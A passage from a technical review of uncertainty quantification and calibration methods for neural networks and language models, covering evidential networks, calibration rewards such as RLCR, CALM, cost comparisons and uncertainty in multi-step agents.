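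In *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2024) follow ordinary training with further training on a loss that adds the prediction's entropy for training examples the network gets right and subtracts it for those it gets wrong. They update the two groups after every epoch and keep them equal in size. The method aims to improve the separation between right and wrong predictions, which label smoothing damages, and it gave the best result on more than 60% of their metrics. However, it needs training errors to learn from, and a network with 99.99% training accuracy, like Singh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline, makes only about five errors on 50,000 images.

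### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. For each class k, it predicts an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0. The numbers α_k = e_k + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The mean probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the α_k over all classes. A larger S makes the distribution narrower.

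| α for two classes | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected log loss if the classes are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Evidential deep learning interprets a small S as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, the first row represents ignorance, and the last row represents high confidence that a coin is fair.

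The training labels do not determine S. As the last column shows, the expected log loss falls as the distribution narrows, even though the mean is right in every row. Expected squared error also falls, because it includes the distribution's variance. Minimising such a loss pushes the evidence towards infinity unless a regulariser, an added penalty on evidence, limits it, so S reflects the strength of that penalty. If the penalty applies to every example, twice as much data with the same label frequencies doubles both the loss and the penalty, so the best S stays the same even though epistemic uncertainty should fall.

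Gillis and Trappenberg list the practical symptoms: results depend on the choice of regulariser, the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and the basic model tends to be overconfident far from the training data. Prior networks address the last problem by training on foreign inputs as well, which works only to the extent that those inputs resemble the ones the model later receives. Posterior networks instead fit a density to the network's internal features and derive the evidence from it, which ties S to the training data, much as in DDU.

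### What post-training does to a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token by minimising log loss, which directly rewards accurate probabilities. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning fine-tunes it on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the answers people prefer. Neither step rewards the model for being right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%.

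OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the usual reference for how post-training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

Newer studies suggest that there are causes besides human feedback. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, regardless of the tuning dataset. Label smoothing during tuning reduced the calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers varied more with the wording of the question.

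Reasoning can also harm calibration, even without post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether the share of a model's samples that give the same answer, however worded, matches how often that answer is right. The two matched for nearly all base models that answered immediately, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first.

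The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

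Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also encourages overconfidence. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. Training therefore favours the second model, whose samples all agree even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

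Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the effect in Qwen3-8B. Training with this reward raised the model's average confidence on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36, but this smaller change is weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

### A reward for accurate confidence

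Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

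The best stated confidence is therefore q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. An obviously wrong answer given with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, so training does not favor such answers.

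A logarithmic score would create that problem. The expected reward would be p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably weighted correctness reward prevents this for any bounded proper score, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

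*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the reward a practical meaning. Suppose a user accepts answers only at or above a confidence target t. An accepted answer earns 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, and a rejected one earns nothing. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, this score is

∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR thus trains for users with every possible target at once. The paper's own method, RLEC, trains the model to answer or abstain at a stated target.

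A drawback of RLCR is that it rewards improvement least on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases.

### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other collections of trivia, science, commonsense and mathematics questions.

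| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other data: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| … with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| … with a hidden-state probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| … using answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
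| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, ECE equaled the error rate on both sets and the AUROC was 0.50, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. The separate classifier came close, but it is a second fine-tuned model of the same size that has to run on every answer.

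The table leaves out a simple alternative to RLCR's stated confidence, the probability that the correctness-trained model gave to its answer tokens. This probability ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Its ECE was poor, but Platt scaling could probably correct that with a few hundred labelled answers without changing the ranking. The experiment therefore does not show that calibration has to be part of the reward for familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR ranked answers clearly better (0.68 against 0.60), and rescaling cannot close that gap. However, RLCR's ECE on those questions was still high, at 0.21.

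The mathematics results were more mixed. A version that first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made it lose earlier skills.

### Successors to RLCR in 2026

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration on AIME 2024 but reduced accuracy compared with the plain correctness reward. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, training that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while calibration requires lower confidence. Their proof of this conflict holds accuracy fixed, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof does not contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible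 model, not how training moves towards it.

DCPO gives separate rewards to the reasoning and to the confidence statement, so that each reward changes only its own tokens. It also makes the confidence target steadier by using the accuracy of the group of responses that training already samples for each question. If five of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.625, whereas a single response can only score 0 or 1. On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. The model's accuracy matched that of training with the plain correctness reward and was 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

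RLCR can also leave the stated confidence unchanged. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If all eight responses to a question state 90%, correct ones earn 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81, but no response shows that stating 60% would have earned more.

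*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports such a case. Over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Supervised fine-tuning alone, from the same starting point, reached an ECE of 0.031. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because its examples can contain confidence values that the model would never produce on its own.

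### CALM and temperature scaling

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, try to build the temperature into training. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset for the logits, and trains these together with a low-rank adapter. It is a bilevel optimisation, in which one problem contains another:

1. The lower level fits the adapter to minimise the log loss on training answers, given the current multipliers and offsets.
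2. The upper level adjusts the multipliers and offsets to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs, subject to the adapter still being the best fit.

Solving this exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters. CALM instead trains a copy of the model for 20 steps, measures how much higher the current model's loss is than the copy's, and updates the current model in a direction meant to raise entropy while closing that gap.

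The upper level uses no labels, so its objective cannot distinguish a calibrated model from one that is too cautious. Jin and colleagues argue that a model moving from overconfidence towards uniform guessing may pass through a point where confidence matches accuracy. Whether it stops near that point depends largely on the learning rates. They chose the rates that gave the lowest ECE among settings that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. The ECEs listed for the chosen settings are identical to the reported test results, which suggests that they chose the settings on the test set and thereby favoured CALM.

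The four models tested had already gone through preference training. In the shifted setting, CALM and temperature scaling used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, while the test used multiple-choice questions. In the matched setting, both methods and the test used multiple-choice questions. The figures are ECEs.

| Model | Original | Shifted: temperature | Shifted: CALM | Matched: temperature | Matched: CALM |
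|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Under the shift, CALM did better than temperature scaling on three of the four models. Scaling went wrong because the temperature fitted on Alpaca didn't suit the multiple-choice questions. For Llama, that temperature was 0.53, which raises confidence, whereas the right one for the questions was 2.18, which lowers it.

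CALM's largest calibration gain was on Mistral, but the model's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. A version of CALM with a single multiplier and offset preserved accuracy but had an ECE of 0.314. Results for Llama and Mistral varied widely between runs. Over three random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121.

With matched data, temperature scaling calibrated all four models better than CALM did. It also beat CALM's shifted results on all four, so a team that can label a few hundred questions like those its users ask has little reason to use CALM for calibration. Training CALM took about two hours and 38 GB of memory on an A100 graphics processor, while fitting a temperature took less than a minute and 15 GB. CALM is more attractive when labeled questions like these are unavailable. It adds no computation per query, and with matched data it raised accuracy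 by 1 to 2.5 points.

Jin and colleagues also trained the models on one set of open questions and tested them on another. On 300 questions, CALM had an average calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original models. The comparison did not include temperature scaling. Their version of label smoothing failed in this test, with an error of 1.0 on Vicuna, so the good results of label smoothing during instruction tuning do not carry over to every setting.

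### Sampling from a requested distribution

A user can also ask for a random output, such as a number from a Poisson distribution or the name of a random city. The right probability for each answer is then the one the request implies, not the probability that the answer is correct. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one number from a named distribution.

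One version of the training computes the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the allowed outputs are 10, 11 and 20, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The other version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them as ordinary examples. It worked about as well but used about ten times as many training steps.

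The test covered 12 families of distributions absent from training. The error was the average distance between the sorted samples and the values expected under the distribution, relative to the width of the distribution's middle 90%. Fine-tuning typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four.

Changing the sampling temperature did not work as well as fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.246 at a temperature of 1 and 0.209 at a temperature of 3, compared with 0.097 and 0.116 for the two fine-tuned versions. At a temperature of 3, no model produced valid numbers more than 30% of the time. Temperature also doesn't change which numbers are more likely than others, so a model that wrongly gives 7 a higher probability than 3 will do so at every temperature. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, ten of the twelve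 original models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen model and the smallest Gemma model.

The training carried over to requests without a stated distribution. When asked repeatedly for random cities, foods or names, Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers 49% of the time after the first kind of training, up from 11%. If a user can write down the distribution, a random number generator is exact and uses less compute, so fine-tuning is useful for these open requests instead.

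The effect on accuracy varied greatly between models. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B did slightly better after fine-tuning, but the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62% to 2% or 3%. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, with reasoning switched off, taught some models to answer without working through the problem.

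## How far stage and place explain cost and strength

A team could choose an uncertainty method more easily if the stage and place at which a method acts predicted its cost and benefits. The table compares the main cases on cost. Cost per query is a multiple of the cost of one ordinary answer, so 1 means no noticeable extra work.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per query | Extra memory | Data needed | Access needed | What it can change |
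|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Under a minute | 1 | One number | Labelled held-out examples | Logits or probabilities | Confidence, not the predicted class |
| Split conformal prediction | Sorting held-out scores | 1 for a classifier | One number | Labelled held-out examples | A score for each label | Returns a set of answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | About ten answers per fitting question | 1 | One vector | Unlabelled questions | Hidden states | Adds a score |
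| Last-layer Laplace | One pass over the training data | Just over 1, or more with sampling | A covariance matrix | Training data | Weights | Confidence, input by input |
| Laplace-LoRA | Curvature of the finished adapter | 4.4 | About 5 million numbers | Fine-tuning data | Weights and gradients | Confidence, input by input |
| Semantic entropy | None | 6 to 11, plus entailment checks | A small entailment model | None | Text | Adds a score |
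| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network has dropout | 10 to 100 | None | None | Weights | Confidence and predicted class |
| UAT-LITE | None if the network has dropout | 23 | Running statistics | None | Weights and attention scores | Confidence and predicted class |
| BLoB | Slightly longer fine-tuning | 10 | 1.6 million numbers | Fine-tuning data | Training | Confidence and predicted class |
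| Deep ensemble of 5 | Four more training runs | 5 | Four more networks | Training data | Training | Confidence and predicted class |
| SNGP | One modified training run | Just over 1 | About 1 million numbers | Training data | Training | Confidence and predicted class |
| VMoER | Up to ten more epochs | 1.01 | A small network per changed router | Fine-tuning data | Training | Routing, and through it the answer |
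| RLCR | A reinforcement-learning run | A few more tokens | None | Questions with checkable answers | Training | Answers and stated confidence |

The figures come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between rows mean much. Stage seems to be a better guide to when a method uses compute than to how much it uses. Inference-time methods need little or no preparation but add work to every query. Most post-hoc methods add almost no compute after fitting, except Laplace-LoRA. Training-time methods all need a training run, but their compute per query ranges from about 1 to 10.

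### Fixed cost and cost per query

If a method has a fixed cost F and adds a cost e to each query, its total cost over N queries is

C(N) = F + N · e

A method with a higher fixed cost F₁ and a lower cost per query e₁ overtakes a rival with F₂ and e₂ after

N* = (F₁ − F₂) / (e₂ − e₁)

queries. Take a semantic entropy probe and semantic entropy itself. A team fits the probe on n questions with m sampled answers each, and the rival samples k extra answers per query. Assume that all answers are equally long and that fitting and running the probe cost nothing. Then F₁ = nm, e₁ = 0, F₂ = 0 and e₂ = k, so N* = nm/k. With 2,000 fitting questions and ten answers in both cases, the probe breaks even after 2,000 queries. If the rival makes do with five answers, it takes 4,000.

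When m = k, the break-even point equals the number of fitting questions. The price and length of an answer cancel out, as do the entailment checks, which both methods need. The probe saves money only if the team passes this point before replacing the model, which would require a new probe. Even then, the probe is the less accurate of the two methods.

Labels can cost more than computation. Suppose an answer costs $0.001 to generate and a person charges $0.50 to mark it right or wrong. A correctness probe trained on 2,000 marked answers then costs $1,002 to prepare, while sampling ten extra answers costs $0.01 per query. The probe breaks even with sampling after about 100,000 queries, fifty times as many as the probe that needs no labels requires.

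By the same formula, extra training can take less total compute than extra inference. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs. If a training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, training one network on the 50,000 images takes the equivalent of 30 million passes, and the four additional networks of an ensemble take 120 million. The ensemble then adds 4 passes to each query, while dropout with 30 passes adds 29, so the ensemble uses less compute in total after 120 million / 25 = 4.8 million queries. A busy photo service might handle that many in a day, though a research group never will.

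### Where the random part begins

Place affects cost because everything after the first random component has to run again for each sample. If a share f of the computation comes before that component, T samples cost

f + T(1 − f)

ordinary passes. Thirty samples cost 30 passes if the randomness starts in the first layer, 15.5 if it starts halfway, and 1.29 if it affects only the last 1% of the computation. BLoB is slow for this reason. VMoER samples in the middle of the network but stays cheap because its experts run only once.

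Mucsányi and colleagues timed their methods on batches of images. The table converts their averages into multiples of the time for an ordinary network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow ensemble (shared network, several output layers) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SNGP | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| DDU | 3.2 | 39 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32 | 35 |
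| SWAG, 30 samples | 51 | 49 |

The figures for Laplace and the deep ensemble are the least certain, because the paper describes them in one place as forward times and in another as including the time taken to construct the method.

The term "single-pass" can understate how much computation a method needs. DDU runs the network once, but then compares the features with one Gaussian per class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, this takes roughly 1,000 × 2,048², or four billion, multiplications per image, about as many as the ResNet-50 network itself. The measured slowdown is larger than this count implies, so the implementation probably adds to it. DDU was faster than an ensemble on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but slower than dropout on ImageNet.

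Restricting the randomness to the end of the network also limits the uncertainty it can represent. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout in the last layer alone clearly improved on an ordinary softmax but recovered only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of a deep ensemble. All the samples share the same features, so differences between them cannot reflect uncertainty about those features. In TreeNets, several networks share their early layers and branch at a chosen depth. Branching earlier takes more computation but allows the networks' predictions to differ more.

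### Methods that span several cells

Monte Carlo dropout samples at inference, and it needs no extra work beforehand only if the network was trained with dropout. Otherwise, the team has to either retrain the network with dropout or add dropout afterwards with a fitted correction. The second option combines post-hoc and inference-time work.

The Laplace approximation also spans cells, because it is fitted post-hoc but a team can use the fitted distribution either through a closed formula or by sampling on every query. Mucsányi and colleagues took the first route on CIFAR-10, using the linear approximation of the network. On ImageNet, the required derivatives would have taken about 450 GB of graphics memory, so they sampled weights instead. The amount of computation per query may therefore have differed between the two datasets, even though the method's stage was the same.

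The stage at which a distribution over weights is fitted still matters because it can affect the network's predictions. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Laplace fit leaves the trained network as it was, whereas variational inference takes part in training and may change how well the network predicts. A hospital with an approved classifier can therefore add a Laplace approximation and keep the original predictions alongside it, while variational inference would produce a new classifier that needs approval.

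### Is earlier and deeper intervention stronger?

Acting early can help because further training can lower refinement error, which no function of the output can do. Acting deep inside the network may also help, since the activations may contain information that never reaches the output. Neither benefit is guaranteed. Label smoothing acts during training, but on CIFAR-10 it made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

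The best evidence for acting during training comes from the adapter experiments, because the methods they compared all act in the same place. In these experiments, training with noise helped more by finding better weights than by measuring the uncertainty around them.

Much of the older support for the claim comes from a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues of image classifiers and other networks under distribution shift. They compared methods including variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and temperature scaling, and measured accuracy and calibration as the shift grew. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the standard demonstration that ensembles degrade most gradually. Dropout generally did worse, and temperature scaling could leave a network assigning high confidence to wrong predictions on shifted data.

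Even these results do not fit the claim well. Variational inference and deep ensembles both act on the weights during training, yet the ensembles did better. The usual explanation is that ensembles reach separate solutions while variational inference stays around one, which is not a difference in stage or place. In later work, larger single networks matched the ensembles on moderately shifted images, and temperature scaling removed part of the ensembles' advantage in log loss. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal computation, since an ensemble of five networks gets five times as much training as the methods it is compared with.

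### Three kinds of strength

Mucsányi and colleagues tested many more methods on equal terms. They reimplemented 19 and trained all but one on ImageNet for 50 epochs from the same ResNet-50 starting point, then repeated the best settings with five random seeds. The exception, DUQ, was too unstable for ImageNet. The experiments took a year and a half of GPU time. The ranking of the methods depended on the task.

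The two post-hoc methods that use held-out data, temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation, had a far lower calibration error (ECE) than the ordinary network but ranked errors no better. Most of the other methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, were also within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC for ranking errors. Two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

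If anything, the comparison favoured methods that produce several predictions. For each of these, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning the predictions into one score and reported the best. They also chose each method's training settings by how well it ranked errors. Many methods still tied with an ordinary softmax, which suggests there was little left to gain on familiar images.

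The third test mixed familiar images with corrupted copies, at a severity that reduced accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which is post-hoc and acts on the internal computation, came first. It measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class at several layers, and a small classifier combines the distances. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. It also acts on the internal computation, by measuring density in the network's features, but unlike the Mahalanobis method it changes training too.

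The Mahalanobis method had an advantage because its small classifier had trained on images corrupted at exactly the severity used in the test. At the next severity level, deep and shallow ensembles overtook it, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the ordinary network. DDU's poor result doesn't apply to every kind of unfamiliar input either. It separated house numbers from animals and vehicles very well, but those images differ from each other much more than a blurred photograph differs from the original.

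These results suggest that the information a method uses predicts its strength better than its stage does. Held-out labels show how overconfident a model is, so they can be used to calibrate it. Separately trained networks make different errors, so averaging their outputs gives better predictions. A detector of inputs unlike the training data needs either a description of that data or examples of inputs to reject. If it relies on examples, it may detect only similar inputs.

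Method rankings on small datasets are also poor predictors of rankings on larger ones. The rank correlation between results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.66 for ECE, 0.50 for ranking errors and 0.37 for detecting corrupted images. The top method differed between the two datasets on nine of thirteen measures.

The effect of shift also differed between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the methods became worse at ranking errors as corruption reduced accuracy, consistent with the concerns raised in 2019. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the AUROC for ranking errors stayed nearly constant for every method except Mahalanobis. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's greater variety made the difference, but they cannot confirm this because the two sets of experiments also used different architectures and training schedules.

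### Which combinations add up

The gains from two methods add up when the methods correct different errors. In Rahaman and Thiery's study of CIFAR-100 ensembles, temperature scaling alone lowered the log loss of a single network by 0.10, and ensembling alone lowered it by 0.39. Together they lowered it by 0.40, not the 0.49 expected if the gains were independent, because ensembling had already removed most of the overconfidence that scaling would have corrected.

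On BERT, adding UAT-LITE to temperature scaling did not reduce ECE further. Both methods mostly lowered the model's confidence, and temperature scaling had already lowered it by about the right amount with a single fitted parameter.

Sampling around one solution and training several solutions complement each other. Gillis and Trappenberg report that MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG distribution to each of several independently trained networks, closes much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles. But combining two sampling methods multiplies the number of passes per query. Five networks with 30 weight samples each need 150 passes, whereas five networks with an added temperature still need only five.

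A system can also use separate scores to detect unfamiliar inputs and to rank errors. In the ImageNet benchmark, the Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary network's uncertainty. It could reject unfamiliar images, while the network's uncertainty could determine which of the remaining answers a person should check. The Mahalanobis score would be useless for choosing those answers because it could not separate right from wrong answers on familiar images.

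Conformal prediction combines with almost any of these methods because it can use whatever score they produce. Its threshold has to be fitted last, because retraining, changing the number of samples or refitting the temperature would change the scores.

### What other classifications capture

Gillis and Trappenberg sort methods by whether their set of predictions comes from separately parameterised members, samples of a posterior or a closed formula, and by whether they involve the full network, only its last layer on a shared base, or a single deterministic network. This explains differences in computing requirements that stage and place don't. BLoB and deep ensembles both belong to training and weight space, but BLoB draws new weights for every query, while an ensemble uses the same five networks each time.

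Gillis and Trappenberg's scheme still doesn't separate strong methods from weak ones. Deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble are in the same cell, yet they rate the first high and the second low, on both calibration and detecting foreign inputs, because Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that BatchEnsemble's members compute nearly identical functions. They inferred some of their ratings from a method's design rather than from test results. To capture the difference between such methods, they mark separately which ones reach several distinct solutions. They also distinguish the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them, and the choice of measure can affect the results. For one Gaussian process method on ImageNet, the mean entropy of the sampled predictions detected corrupted images better than their mutual information did, although mutual information is the usual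 measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Ou and colleagues classify methods by six properties: the type of method, the source of uncertainty, the access required, the training required, the computation and the kind of evaluation. One source of uncertainty they list is the input. Some methods reword a prompt several times and check whether the answer changes, and test-time augmentation does something similar with cropped images. Neither approach fits naturally under output, weight space or internal computation.

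Their scale for computation is less helpful. It has three levels: low for at most one model call, medium for several calls and high for anything that needs training. Semantic entropy is therefore "medium" and a semantic entropy probe is "high". In the break-even example, that order is right only for the first 2,000 queries.

He and colleagues classify methods by the source of the uncertainty: the data, the model or both. They divide model uncertainty further into the choice of architecture, the learned parameters and differences between training and test data. This helps identify what kind of uncertainty a project has to deal with before anyone chooses a stage. If a river gauge gives noisy readings, training more networks will not remove the noise. If nobody knows which architecture suits the problem, an ensemble needs different architectures to account for that uncertainty. Classifying by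 stage and place puts such an ensemble in the same cell as one whose networks all share an architecture.

Methods rarely measure one source of uncertainty alone. Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty of twelve methods into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this would produce a correlation of 0.45 or less.

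They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on a tenth of the data and on all of it. With all the data, a deep ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as it should. Its estimated aleatoric uncertainty also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, even though training on more images of the same kind cannot make an image less ambiguous. A label such as "aleatoric" therefore describes what a formula is meant to measure, and a team should check on its own data whether the formula does measure it.

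In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) add a stage before training, dividing methods into data processing, training and evaluation. Data processing includes correcting doubtful labels and replacing a single label with a distribution over labels, for example when grading breast cancer tissue. This can reduce uncertainty that every later method would otherwise treat as noise. They concede that the border between data processing and early training is blurred. The evaluation stage combines post-hoc calibration with repeated sampling, which require very different amounts of computation, and dropout appears under both training and evaluation.

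Language-model agents plan, search and use tools over many steps, which raises a problem that none of these schemes covers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the family of methods and the step of the agent's work, such as planning, retrieval or memory. The sources include aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as well as unreliable tools, errors that accumulate over steps, and false agreement between agents. For example, if a search tool returns an outdated page, ten sampled answers based on it may agree but be wrong.

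Calibrating each step is not enough either. Suppose a task has two steps, both must succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying the two gives 25%. If the same hidden fact decides both steps, the task actually succeeds 50% of the time. If the fact that makes the first step succeed makes the second fail, it never succeeds. In general, for steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

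P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The confidence scores for the individual steps do not contain ρ. The formula also assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step later, but many agents can.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, so they recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in the task.

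Even when the estimated chance of failure is well calibrated, what an agent should do next also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. If both actions have a 10% chance of error, it may be sensible to let the agent open the file but to ask a person before it sends the email.
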